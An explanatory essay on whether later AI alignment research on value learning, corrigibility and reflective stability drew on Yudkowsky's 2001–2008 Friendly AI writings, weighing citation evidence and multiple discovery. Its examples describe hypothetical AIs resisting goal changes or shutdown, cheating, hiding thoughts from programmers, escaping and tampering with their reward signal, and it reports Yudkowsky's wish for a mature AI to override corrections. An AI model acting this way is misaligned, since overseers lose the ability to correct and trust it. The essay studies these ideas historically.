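# Did academic AI alignment research draw on early Friendly AI writing or rediscover its ideas?

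## What were the early Friendly AI texts, and what later research do they resemble?

AI alignment is the study of how to make an artificial intelligence system pursue what people want it to pursue. University groups and AI companies took up the subject mostly in the 2010s. A decade earlier, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit, had published proposals about it under the name "Friendly AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's research fellow, wrote the main ones. He used the name both for advanced AI that benefits people without harming them and for the study of how to build it. Parts of his texts look much like academic papers from ten or fifteen years later. It is harder to tell whether the later researchers took anything from him, since two people can write similar things for several reasons.

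### The Singularity Institute

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Institute in July 2000. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its stated mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The founders expected to build this AI themselves. When the Institute gained tax-exempt status in April 2001, Yudkowsky wrote in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that its long-term purpose was to design and teach a "seed AI", a program that could understand and rewrite itself and would become the first AI beyond the human level.

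All of this happened outside universities. In the spring of 2001, Yudkowsky, then 21, told the journalist Declan McCullagh in an email that he had not attended high school or college and wanted people to judge him by his present work. He also admitted that the Singularity Institute had no code and was asking for money to start writing it. Leitl (2001) forwarded the email to a mailing list in *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*. The Institute was still tiny three years later, when it used its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), to ask donors to match a $10,000 grant for its one named research fellow. In February 2005 it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area.

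In January 2013 the Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Singularity University, a separate organisation, had just acquired the Institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and the two had agreed that one of them should stop using the word "Singularity". MIRI (2013) also said that researchers had reported they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan", and that the new name suited a shift toward technical research. Its publication list reflects that shift. MIRI lists ten items for 2001 to 2009, and Yudkowsky is the sole author of every one dated before 2009. For 2015 alone it lists fourteen, by about a dozen people.

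The copies of the 2001 and 2004 texts on MIRI's site are later typesettings with the organization's new name on the title page. The reference list of the 2001 text includes an article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom dated 2002 and a web page accessed in November 2012. Somebody therefore edited the references after 2001, so the list is poor evidence of what Yudkowsky had read when he wrote the text.

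### The three texts and their readers

In September 2000, Yudkowsky paused work on a longer paper, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, to write *Creating Friendly AI*, which he expected to be a short companion piece. The version history in Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, shows that it grew from 187 kilobytes in January 2001 to 437 in March. He released an "open commentary" draft on 18 April, and Yudkowsky (2001), in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, told the Extropians mailing list that at 740 kilobytes it was more than twice as long as the rest of the parent paper. Version 1.0 followed on 15 June at 909 kilobytes, or 278 pages in the later typesetting, including nearly fifty pages of glossary. The Institute published it on its own website, without a journal or publisher, along with a shorter set of recommendations, the *SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*.

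Yudkowsky made large claims for the draft from the start. In *"Friendly AI" now open for commentary*, a notice for the Foresight Institute (a non-profit concerned with nanotechnology and other future technologies), he called the draft "the first specific proposal" for a design that would produce a benevolent AI.

The second text is shorter and less technical. It deals with what a Friendly AI should aim at, while most of the 2001 text deals with how to build the goal system. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer, and act on that. He put the essay on a wiki attached to the SL4 mailing list in 2004 under the title *Collective Volition*. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Update to Friendly AI theory*, announced it to Foresight readers that June, saying it "isn't technical". The essay became known as *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. His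 view was still changing when he wrote it. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, dated the contents to May 2004 and predicted that they would go out of date in late June, when he planned "to have an unexpected insight". He then added that it had taken two days.

Only the third text came from an academic press. "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" is a 38-page chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković and published by Oxford University Press in 2008. The publisher matters when counting citations because an academic in 2015 could readily cite an Oxford chapter but would have needed a reason to cite a self-published web document from 2001.

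Yudkowsky addressed the 2001 draft to "the academic and futurist communities", and the futurists responded. The Extropians mailing list was a meeting place for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", was a smaller list, started in February 2000, that covered superintelligent AI and risks to human survival. Version 1.0 opens with praise from two readers, Ben Goertzel, then chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, and Eric Drexler, chairman of the Foresight Institute. An introductory article, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), reached a wider audience through KurzweilAI.net, the website of inventor Ray Kurzweil.

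At least one persistent reader, Bill Hibbard, was an academic computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. He attacked the *Guidelines* in 2003, and his page *SIAI critique* records an argument on SL4 that Goertzel joined. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) granted that the newer essay improved on the *Guidelines*, which had relied on words like "valid" and "good" without defining them, but he complained that it still gave too little weight to politics. He also saw the Oxford chapter early. In June 2006 Yudkowsky was circulating "Two draft papers", whose subjects match his two contributions to the 2008 book. Hibbard (2006) replied in *Re: Two draft papers*, which went to four lists including SL4, and objected to the use of his own proposal as an example of a design that would fail. The chapter therefore had readers two years before it was published,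 and they were largely the same people who had read the earlier texts.

The mailing-list archives are good evidence that the 2001 text circulated among transhumanists, but weak evidence that it circulated more widely, because they only record people who replied. They would not show a graduate student who read the text and never mentioned it.

### Three later lines of research

In **value learning**, a system infers what people value from evidence, instead of having programmers write the values in by hand. For example, a programmer who writes rules for a robot that tidies the living room may forget to make an exception for a half-finished jigsaw on the floor. A robot that learns values might notice that everyone walks around the puzzle, and leave it where it is.

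The idea in the 2001 text closest to later research on value learning is what Yudkowsky called external reference semantics. He proposed that the AI treat its supergoals as uncertain hypotheses about what is Friendly, not as the definition of Friendliness. A supergoal is a goal that the AI pursues as an end in itself and that gives its other goals their value. Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) and Nate Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), both on MIRI's publication list, address the same subject. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, also addressed it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), where a robot and a person play a game whose scoring only the person knows. Russell's group calls the problem of making a system's objective match what people want "value alignment".

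**Corrigibility** is the property of cooperating with correction or shutdown by the system's makers, despite an incentive to resist. That incentive can arise without malice. Suppose a warehouse program scores a point for every parcel it sorts, and a manager who sees it crushing fragile parcels reaches for the off switch. The program can't sort parcels while it is off, so if it plans ahead, it has a reason to block the switch. If the manager awards enough points for being off, the program has a reason to crush parcels on purpose to get shut down. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when told to and neither prevents nor provokes the command.

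Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong made it a research subject whether an AI would let people correct it or shut it down. Their paper, *Corrigibility*, was a 2014 MIRI technical report that they presented at a workshop the next year. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong followed with *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), and the Berkeley group with *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Ryan Carey replied to the Berkeley paper the same year in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. Yudkowsky's 2001 text has a section on "unity of will", his term for programmers and an AI cooperating even where a human observer would think it against the AI's interests. The later papers address a similar situation, but judging how similar the reasoning is would take a closer look at the 2001 text.

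An agent has **reflective stability** if it would choose to keep its goals and its way of making decisions when able to rewrite itself. For example, a chess program built to win might be able to edit its own code so that it aims to capture pawns instead. It would judge that edit by its current goal, predict that it would lose more games, and reject the edit. Rejecting such an edit is fairly easy, but it is harder for the program to establish that it can trust a cleverer version of itself. It cannot check in advance every move that version will make, so it needs some general grounds for relying on that version's reasoning.

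Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that systems with almost any goal would tend to protect it from change. The problem of trust became a mathematical one at a workshop in November 2012. MIRI (2013) reported four participants: Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff published *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* in 2013. Twelve years earlier, Yudkowsky had assured Foresight readers that his architecture would survive an AI's changes to its own source code, including the goal system.

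The three topics overlap, so it is easy to find precursors and to count the same one more than once. An agent that firmly keeps a mistaken goal will also resist correction, while an agent that is unsure of its goal has some reason to let people correct it. A single passage from 2001 about uncertain supergoals can therefore look like a precursor of all three.

### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
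| April–June 2001 | *Creating Friendly AI*: open draft, then version 1.0 |
| May–June 2004 | *Collective Volition*, later *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* |
| June 2006 | Discussion of Yudkowsky's draft chapters on four mailing lists |
| 2008 | *Global Catastrophic Risks*; Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* |
| 2011 | Dewey's *Learning What to Value* |
| November 2012 | Four-person workshop on logic, probability and reflection |
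| January 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI |
| 2013 | *Tiling Agents* |
| 2014 | Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which brought the subject to a wide readership; *Corrigibility* as a technical report |
| 2015 | *Corrigibility* at an academic workshop; *The Value Learning Problem* |
| 2016 | *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*; *Safely Interruptible Agents* |
| 2017 | *The Off-Switch Game*; *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* |

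MIRI researchers did much of the founding work on corrigibility and reflective stability, with Yudkowsky as a co-author, so they clearly knew of his early work. It is still unclear whether he and his colleagues built on the early texts or set them aside and started again. The Berkeley papers on value alignment came from a different institution with its own research tradition, so we need evidence that they are connected to the early texts at all.

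### Four ways in which two texts can be alike

Influence is a causal path from an earlier text or author to a later one. It can be direct, as when someone reads *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) and uses it. It can also be indirect, as when a computer scientist who has never read that text reads a book by someone who has. Citations are a fairly good record of direct influence but a poor record of indirect influence.

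In independent rediscovery, no path of influence connects the early texts to the later research. An engineer who had never come across the Singularity Institute could repeatedly watch robots exploit badly written reward functions and conclude that machines should learn the reward from people.

Two texts may also resemble each other because both drew on an older work. For example, in the 2001 text Yudkowsky discusses "wireheading", in which an AI starts to pursue its internal indicator of success instead of what the indicator was supposed to track. He notes that the problem had already appeared in Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983. A later author writing about the same problem could have learned of it from Lenat.

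Two texts merely resemble each other when they share no more than a topic or a word. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 about teaching an AI Friendliness, and the Berkeley group wrote in 2016 about a person teaching a robot, but many people have written about teaching machines. The earlier passage anticipates the later paper only if it describes the same problem and the same mechanism for dealing with it.

One paper can have several of these relations at once, because its problem and its methods can come from different sources. A researcher might take the worry about superintelligence from Bostrom's book and the mathematics from inverse reinforcement learning, the technique of inferring the reward an agent is pursuing from its observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Russell published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, the year before *Creating Friendly AI*.

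## What would show influence rather than independent rediscovery?

### Multiple discovery and disputes over priority

Scientists often reach the same result without knowing of each other's work, so even a close resemblance between two texts does not show that the later author had read the earlier one. In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1961) called discoveries that several people make independently "multiples" and those that only one person makes "singletons". He proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*) and that singletons, rather than multiples, need a special explanation. A singleton might arise, for instance, because a second researcher saw the first one's paper in print and dropped the project.

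One of his cases was Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English chemist and physicist. Many of Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again. They could not have borrowed from work that nobody knew about, so this is unusually clear proof of rediscovery. No such proof is possible for Friendly AI, because Yudkowsky's text was publicly available online from 2001.

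Multiples can also be years apart. Merton wrote, in a passage reproduced in *Merton's sociology of science* (2009), that scientists sometimes unknowingly repeat a discovery that somebody else made long before. He thought discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. Both conditions were easier to meet in 2016 than in 2001. By 2016, more people were worrying about how to specify a machine's goals, and algorithms for inferring rewards from behaviour had been in print for sixteen years.

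Many people have discovered for themselves that multiples, discoveries made independently by more than one person, are common. Merton (1963) listed scientists, historians, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists among those who had pointed this out over the previous century and a half. But describing a discovery more loosely makes more cases count as multiples, and it also makes it easier to read later ideas into an old text.

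In his 1957 article "Priorities in Scientific Discovery", Merton argued that quarrels over who was first are so common and bitter mainly because science rewards originality, rather than because scientists are vain. Once a finding is public, recognition is nearly all that the discoverer still owns of it. Scientists therefore treat misplaced credit as an injustice, and a discoverer's friends and followers often fight harder than the discoverer does. So it is ordinary behaviour in science for an admirer of Yudkowsky to insist that he had an idea first. This tells us little about whether anyone used his version, since he could have been first without influencing the people who came later.

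### Kinds of evidence, from strongest to weakest

The best evidence of influence is a citation that credits the earlier text with the idea in question. If a 2016 paper about robots attributed its treatment of goals as hypotheses to *Creating Friendly AI*, that would nearly settle the question. A citation in an introductory list of works on the dangers of AI would be much weaker evidence, because it would show that the author knew of the text but perhaps not that the author had read it.

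Researchers who study citation have long disagreed about why authors cite. *Taking the Measure of Science* (1981) reviews the main theories. In 1965 the sociologist Norman Kaplan described citation as a repayment of intellectual debts, but he doubted that scientists did this consistently, and he suspected that a reference list is no more a true history of the research than the paper itself is. Nigel Gilbert argued in 1977 that authors mainly cite to persuade, and that they may cite respected papers to "shine in their reflected glory" even if those papers have little to do with their results. The review calls citations made out of habit "knee-jerk references" and gives the example of a 1951 paper on measuring protein that was cited over 10,000 times in 1979 alone. A citation of a famous book about AI risk on the first page of a technical paper can also be made out of habit.

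An author may also add a citation after finishing the work, because a referee or colleague has pointed out an older text. The citation gives credit for the earlier idea, but the older text did not influence the newer one. Comparing successive drafts can sometimes reveal such additions.

**Acknowledgements** record influences that don't fit in a bibliography, such as a conversation over lunch. Thanking someone for suggesting the central idea is almost as strong evidence of influence as citing them for it, but thanks for comments on a draft only show contact after the draft existed, when the author probably already had the idea.

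**An author's testimony**, in an interview or a memoir, can be detailed, but people forget where they met an idea and may sincerely believe that they invented it. The later author is usually in a better position to know what he or she read than the earlier author, who also has something to gain from claiming influence. A professor gains little by crediting a self-published web document, so the credit is easier to believe. A professor's denial is good evidence against deliberate borrowing, but the idea may still have come from a half-remembered blog post or a remark by a colleague who had read the text.

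**Distinctive shared wording** can reveal an unacknowledged connection. If a later paper on the same problem used the phrase "external reference semantics", coincidence would be a poor explanation, but shared use of common words like "friendly" or "goal" proves nothing. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence, because two people who reason well about a problem may reach the same truth but are unlikely to make the same mistake. Editors of ancient texts use shared copying errors in this way to work out which manuscripts descend from which. However, writers can also pick up terms from third parties. Someone who wrote about "wireheading" in 2012 could have learned the term from a mailing list without reading the 2001 text. Different wording is not much evidence against influence either, because academics routinely put borrowed ideas into their own field's terms.

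**Documented contact** means a meeting, job, correspondence or joint paper that connected the later author with the earlier one. It shows that an idea could have passed between them and from what date, so a 2014 workshop cannot explain an idea the later author published in 2012. It does not show which idea passed or in which direction.

**Mere opportunity** is the weakest, since every AI researcher after 2001 had it, including the thousands who never heard of *Creating Friendly AI*.

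### Why authors leave out their sources

Michael and Barbara MacRoberts argued for decades that reference lists are a bad guide to influence. They read papers, identified earlier works that had influenced them, and checked whether the bibliographies listed those works. *Quantitative measures of communication in science* (1986) reports that very little of the influence appeared there. *What's wrong with citation analysis?*, a Scientific American blog post on the dispute, reports that a series of their studies found that authors cite only about 30% of their influences.

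Citations miss some influences because they came through conversation, and others because a review article gets the credit for the research it summarises. The same could easily happen with Friendly AI, since a researcher who met one of Yudkowsky's ideas in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* would normally cite Bostrom. The MacRobertses thought the only way to find out what had influenced a piece of research was to stay close to the scientist at work, examine the lab notebooks and note what he or she read, which nobody can do now for a paper from 2014.

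MacRoberts and MacRoberts mainly objected to using citation counts to judge researchers, and in *The mismeasure of science* (2018) they were still complaining that most people had brushed their criticisms aside. Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, did reply. In *Letters to the Editor* he asked whether every current discussion of citation analysis had to cite his 1979 book, and he pointed out that the MacRobertses had themselves left out a large literature. His question is fair, because some uncited influences are commonplaces that no reader expects an author to trace, and an author is more likely to name the source of a paper's central idea than the source of a background fact. Some evidence also suggests that citations work well in aggregate. According to *Taking the Measure of Science*, histories based on citation counts agreed "rather uncannily" with histories that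 scholars had compiled from other sources.

Another problem with the 70% figure is how the MacRobertses identified influence. They counted it when it was evident from the text that an author had used another's work, directly or through secondary sources. That may be a safe judgement about an established fact with a known origin. But where several people could have had the same idea, a reader using this method would record every rediscovery as an uncited influence. The figure is therefore a good reason not to make much of a missing citation, but it is not an estimate of how often AI researchers hid or forgot Yudkowsky's influence.

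Authors also leave out works they know. The Scientist's *Citation amnesia* collected comments from a survey in which one respondent complained that competitors deliberately excluded his or her work. Another wrote that people presume papers in lower-impact journals are second-rate and find them easy to ignore. These complaints come from people who felt wronged, so we can't infer from them how common the practice is. Still, a web document with no journal or referee ranks below even a paper in a low-impact journal.

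### Obliteration by incorporation

Papers can also stop citing a source because its idea has become accepted knowledge. Merton (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, called this "obliteration by incorporation." Physicists who use calculus, for example, do not cite Newton or Leibniz for it.

Katherine McCain (2012), in *Assessing Obliteration by Incorporation*, tried to measure the effect for the "evolutionarily stable strategy", a concept the biologist John Maynard Smith helped introduce. She looked for articles whose database records contained the phrase but whose reference lists contained none of the source articles. Their share peaked at 62% in 2002 and was 53% in 2008. When she instead examined the sentences that used the phrase, and excluded authors who cited someone else for it, the percentages were lower and showed no clear trend. So some of the apparent obliteration came from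 authors who credited an intermediary.

Obliteration appeals to anyone who believes that academics absorbed Friendly AI without saying so, because it lets them count the absence of citations as a sign of success. Merton was cautious about such explanations. He suggested that obliteration might be rarer in the social sciences and that this might be why people still cited his book, but he added that he was only "explaining one unknown by another".

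Merton was less careful in explaining why his early research on what became the focus group received little attention. He attributed this to obliteration by incorporation, but David Morgan (2021), in *Robert Merton and the History of Focus Groups*, found that the citation record did not fit this explanation. The pattern looked more like a "sleeping" source, one that researchers neglect for years and then rediscover. The later works that brought focus groups back into social science were a better example of obliteration, because people came to use the method widely without citing any literature.

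Morgan's test also applies to Friendly AI. Researchers can treat an idea as too familiar to cite only after it has become well known in their field. If obliteration explains why AI researchers do not cite *Creating Friendly AI*, there should be an earlier period when they cited it or at least discussed it as common knowledge. Otherwise, the text may have been a sleeping source, or they may simply not have read it.

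### What a missing citation is worth: an invented example

Suppose 200 researchers have each written a paper that resembles an early text. Half of them used the text, directly or through someone else, and the other half reached the idea without it. Of the 100 who did not use it, 5 cite it anyway, out of courtesy or because a referee asked them to. These numbers are invented.

Now suppose that users of the text cite it 70% of the time, as they might with a well-known journal article. Then 30 users and 95 non-users do not cite it. If we pick one of these 125 papers at random, the chance that its author used the text is 30 out of 125, or 24%, which is about half what it was before we knew the citation was missing.

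A missing citation may be much weaker evidence when the source is a self-published web document. If users cite it only 20% of the time, 80 of 100 users and 95 of 100 non-users leave it out. The chance that a paper without the citation used the text is then 80 out of 175, or about 46%, which is barely below the 50% we started with.

| How often users cite the text | Chance of use if the paper does not cite it | Chance of use if the paper cites it |
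|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24% | 93% |
| 30% | 42% | 86% |
| 20% | 46% | 80% |

The middle row uses the MacRoberts figure. The last column shows that a citation is also weaker evidence of influence when people who use earlier work seldom cite it, because courtesy citations then make up a larger share of the total.

The result depends more on the even starting odds than on anything in the table. For a roboticist with no known link to the Singularity Institute, we might start with a 10% chance of influence. At the 20% citing rate, a missing citation lowers that to about 9%. For a regular on the SL4 mailing list, we might start at 80%, and a missing citation lowers that to 77%. Both estimates depend almost entirely on what we knew about the person beforehand, so contact and testimony deserve more attention than missing citations.

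If the same person writes five papers on the subject and cites the text in none of them, the omissions are not independent evidence. An author who regards web documents as unfit to cite will leave them out every time, and later papers often reuse the reference lists of earlier ones. Five independent omissions would lower the probability from 50% to about 30%, even with the 20% citing rate. Because these omissions are related, the true figure is somewhere between 30% and 46%.

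### Grades of evidence

Four grades are enough to sort the possible links between the Friendly AI texts and later research.

| Grade | What it requires |
|---|---|
| **Documented** | The later author credits the earlier text, or its author, with this particular idea, in a citation, an acknowledgement or first-hand testimony. |
| **Probable** | There is no such statement, but the works share distinctive wording or an unusual mechanism, contact came before the later work, and no older source explains the likeness as well. |
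| **Possible** | The later author had contact with the text, its author or an intermediary, but rediscovery or a common source explains the likeness about equally well. |
| **No evidence** | There is only resemblance and the opportunity that everyone had. |

Each grade applies to a single idea rather than a whole paper, because a paper may take its problem from one source and its method from another.

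Independent rediscovery needs its own evidence, beyond a lack of evidence for influence. The author might describe reaching the idea by another route, cite a different source for it, or have a dated draft from before any contact with the early texts. Without such evidence, the question remains open for a paper with no traceable link to those texts.

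## How much of the later ideas do the early texts contain?

We need to know what the early texts contain before asking who borrowed from them. A reader who knows the later papers can easily find their ideas in a 278-page document from 2001, including ideas its author never had.

### Skinner's warning

Historians of political thought have faced this problem for longer. The medieval political writer Marsilius of Padua remarked that a ruler has an executive role and the people a legislative one. Modern commentators argued about whether he had a doctrine of the separation of powers, which constitutional theorists since the American Revolution have treated as a condition of political freedom. The historian Quentin Skinner thought the argument was meaningless, because Marsilius could not have meant to contribute to a debate that did not exist yet. Marsilius had taken his remarks from Aristotle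 and was not writing about political freedom, and the historical account that later inspired the doctrine first appeared some two centuries after his death.

Skinner used this case in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969). The historian Mark Goldie, in *The context of The Foundations*, called it Skinner's most cited article and "strikingly polemical". The article's main rule is that historians should never describe what a writer was doing in terms the writer could not have recognised. Skinner mocked praising thinkers for "anticipating" their successors, since John Locke can hardly have intended to anticipate George Berkeley's metaphysics. He also objected to blaming writers for not reaching a doctrine they never tried to reach.

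Taken strictly, Skinner's rule would stop us from saying that anyone wrote about corrigibility in 2001, because the 2014 definition did not yet exist. That seems too strict. Skinner also held that philosophy has no perennial problems, only particular answers to particular questions, and scholars still dispute his method. *Quentin Skinner's Revised Historical Contextualism* criticizes it, and Blau edited a British Academy volume on Skinner's essay, *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas and Beyond*. In any case, only thirteen years separate *Creating Friendly AI* from *Corrigibility*, and Yudkowsky, who worked on both, was already asking in 2001 how to stop a machine from defending a mistaken goal.

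Skinner's warning is still useful in practice because it suggests four questions to ask about an early passage: whether it states the same problem as the later work, whether it gives the same mechanism for solving it, whether it draws the same consequence, and whether the author rejects similar alternatives. The fourth is the best protection against reading later ideas into the text. A vague passage will fit several later theories, but an author who considers and rejects a similar idea must have had the distinction in mind.

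### An AI that is certain of its goals

The best candidate for an early version of a later idea is section 5.5.1 of the 2001 text, about eleven pages on external reference semantics. Yudkowsky imagined an AI with three supergoals, G1, G2 and G3, and a programmer who wants to remove G3. For example, G3 might be to keep a greenhouse at 35 degrees, and the programmer might have noticed that the plants are dying.

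The AI compares two futures. If it blocks the programmer, its future self will work towards all three of its current goals. If it lets the programmer go ahead, its future self will pursue only G1 and G2. The AI therefore blocks the change, because doing so fulfils three of its current goals instead of two. The dying plants make no difference unless G1 or G2 concerns plants.

The AI judges a change to its goals by the goals it already has, like the chess program that refuses to start capturing pawns for their own sake. Yudkowsky noted an exception in a footnote: an AI that wants to grow might agree to change its goals if its makers would otherwise destroy it. He added that cheating would be even more rational if the AI thought it could get away with it.

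The later papers on corrigibility start from almost the same problem, but they also deal with switching the machine off, while section 5.5.1 deals only with editing its goals. The same arithmetic gives the AI a reason to resist the off switch, but the section doesn't draw that conclusion. A summary of the text on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, also treats resistance to goal changes as the central problem here. It says that external reference semantics become necessary once an AI can resist changes to its supergoals or form the idea of protecting them.

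### Why uncertainty would make the AI accept correction

Yudkowsky took his solution from the way a sensible AI treats its subgoals. Suppose the AI pursues subgoal S1 because it believes that S1 leads to goal G1. If it learns that S1 does not lead to G1, it has no reason to keep S1. It expects to find evidence against S1 only if S1 really is a mistake, so it approves in advance of a rule to drop S1 if such evidence arrives.

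He proposed that supergoals should work the same way. If "keep the greenhouse at 35 degrees" is only the AI's best guess at what is Friendly, the programmer's attempt to delete it is evidence that the guess was wrong, and an AI that blocked the programmer would be discarding that evidence. In his account, the AI's uncertainty about what its supergoals should be gives it a reason to let the programmers change them.

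In his example, a plan has a 90% chance of matching the AI's current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, so the plan has an 81% chance of being Friendly. The doubt about the description usually makes no difference to the AI's choice, because it applies equally to every plan. It does matter when one of the plans would prevent the AI from learning more about Friendliness. A better-informed AI could act on the part of Friendliness that the current description gets wrong, so cutting off the information is undesirable even though the AI does not know what that part contains.

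Yudkowsky also gave a version that requires less abstract reasoning. If the AI has a 90% chance of choosing correctly when it asks the programmers what Friendliness is, and a 50% chance when it doesn't, asking improves its chances by 40 percentage points whatever the answer is. In one of his imagined conversations, a programmer tells an AI to love its parents, and the AI concludes that it should probably turn the universe into copies of him. The AI checks first, because a ten-second delay would do much less harm than obliterating the Midwest by mistake.

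### The Bayesian example

The text also contains a worked example of how the AI would use what the programmers tell it. The AI starts 90% confident that some action X is Friendly. Yudkowsky imagined 100,000 possible worlds and divided them by whether X is Friendly and what the programmer types.

| The programmer types | Worlds where X is Friendly | Worlds where X is unFriendly | Resulting chance that X is Friendly |
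|---|---|---|---|
| "X is Friendly" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| "X is unFriendly" | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

The programmer approves X in 80% of the worlds where X is Friendly and in 1% of those where it is not. Approval is 80 times as likely if X is Friendly, so it raises the odds that X is Friendly from 9 to 1 (90%) to 720 to 1 (99.86%). Even silence slightly raises the AI's confidence, because programmers are more likely to comment on bad actions than on good ones. Yudkowsky called this "an unintended consequence".

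The mathematics is ordinary Bayesian updating, applied to testimony about what the AI should want. The example shows how the AI would interpret an answer, but not why it would protect the programmer's ability to give one. The passage about the value of asking gives that argument, but the section never combines the two in one calculation.

The calculation takes only a few lines. Suppose, with invented values, that a Friendly action is worth 1 and an unFriendly one is worth −5. If the AI acts without listening, the expected value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. If it waits, and drops the plan whenever the programmer calls it unFriendly, then out of 100,000 worlds it goes ahead in 89,991 where the plan is Friendly and 1,000 where it is not. The expected value is then about 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. An AI that was already certain the plan was Friendly would gain nothing by waiting, and would lose a little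 whenever the programmer vetoed the plan by mistake.

This calculation resembles the reasoning behind the 2017 off-switch theorem. Yudkowsky supplied every probability in it but did not make the calculation himself. A modern reader can do it in a minute and may then remember it as part of the 2001 text.

### The alternatives that Yudkowsky rejected

Section 5.5.1 is strongest on the fourth question. Yudkowsky warned that a programmer could attach numbers to an AI's supergoals, call them probabilities and still end up with the wrong kind of system. If events merely raise and lower the numbers, he argued, the numbers are just strengths, and "calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one."

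Suppose a goal gets stronger whenever the programmer types "good". The AI may come to treat the typed word as its real goal, and the easiest way to get the word typed might be to type it itself. A number is a probability only if the AI's current goal could be wrong about something outside the AI.

He made the same point by comparing three ways in which an AI might represent its task. An AI that tries to satisfy whatever is stored under its concept of Friendliness can cheat by storing something easier there. An AI that tries to satisfy a fixed description will not cheat, but it will resist the programmers' attempts to improve the description. An AI that treats the description as an approximation to the real goal, and tries to achieve that goal, will do neither.

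In a footnote to the section, Yudkowsky also rejected the most obvious shortcut, a design whose highest goal is to let the programmers make changes. He called it "adversarial and exploitative and failure-prone" and referred to another of his imagined conversations. In it, the AI decides that its true goal is to make the programmer satisfied with its goal system, and offers to rewire his brain for maximum satisfaction.

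The footnote makes the text more like the Berkeley papers, in which deference also comes from uncertainty about the objective. But it counts against the claim that the text anticipated corrigibility research as a whole, because the text mentions giving an AI a direct motive to accept correction only to warn against it.

### What a modern reader supplies

Even section 5.5.1 has no theorem and no formal model in which to prove one. It does not specify how uncertain the AI must be before it will defer, or what happens as it learns more and becomes less uncertain. Nobody had implemented the design. The argument also relies on the programmers knowing what Friendliness is, and the AI at first believes that they do because they have told it so.

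The text does address human error. Its Bayesian example includes error rates, although these are fixed numbers given to the AI. Yudkowsky also wrote that if programmers claim 99% confidence in a hundred statements and only 95 turn out to be true, the AI should probably start reading "99%" as 95%. He thought a deliberate lie would be much worse than a mistake, because liars might also have tampered with the methods the AI would use to catch them. But this discussion is about trust, and it doesn't model how people make mistakes in a way that would let an AI work out what they really want.

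Yudkowsky's conclusion also departs from corrigibility. He wanted a "truly perfect" Friendly AI to do the right thing even if every programmer was wrong about what that was. In his example, a traffic AI has received thousands of separate instructions to move particular vehicles at 40 miles per hour. If a programmer then says, with only 0.001% confidence, that the next vehicle should go at 39, the AI will still think 40 is more likely to be right. He called this a tiny amount of independence from the programmers, and he wanted the AI to develop much more.

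He did want a young AI to follow human decisions even when they looked wrong to it, after it had complained as much as possible, but he expected a mature AI to "be able to correct the corrections". He thought an AI should accept correction for as long as the humans knew better. He even allowed that it could be Friendly for the AI to hide its thoughts if a programmer were making a serious mistake, although he believed an AI that reached this conclusion would usually be wrong.

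Many of the other proposals in the neighbouring sections had no obvious influence, which readers will miss if they go straight to the familiar passage. In a "wisdom tournament", the AI would work out how it would have behaved if it had been slower, biased or misinformed, or even had an instinct to kill, and would look for ways of thinking that would have kept it Friendly. Yudkowsky worried that the imagined AI might escape and admitted that he was not sure how to prevent it. Under "causal validity semantics", the AI would treat its own source code only as evidence of what the programmers thought it should contain. Neither proposal has a clear successor in the three later lines of research.

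Section 5.5.1, on external reference semantics, anticipates one specific later claim, that an AI has a reason to accept correction if it is uncertain about its goals. The idea gets only one of about twenty main paragraphs in the summary on the Alignment Forum, though a history of value alignment would probably give it most of the space. The text contains so many proposals that one was likely to resemble later research by luck, but a lucky resemblance would probably be limited to the topic, and this one includes the mechanism and the reasons for rejecting rival designs. Later researchers had to supply the formal version of the claim, and the text does not contain a general theory of corrigibility.

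### Self-production and unity of will

The 2001 text also discusses what happens to an AI's goals when it can rewrite itself. Yudkowsky wrote that "[a]ny subgoal that cannot be self-produced is unstable." For example, if someone replaces an AI's fast sorting algorithm with a slow one, the AI will switch back as soon as it notices. If someone deletes the algorithm and every memory of it, the AI will eventually invent it again. He wanted the features that keep an AI Friendly to be equally hard to remove, because the AI would see the need for them itself.

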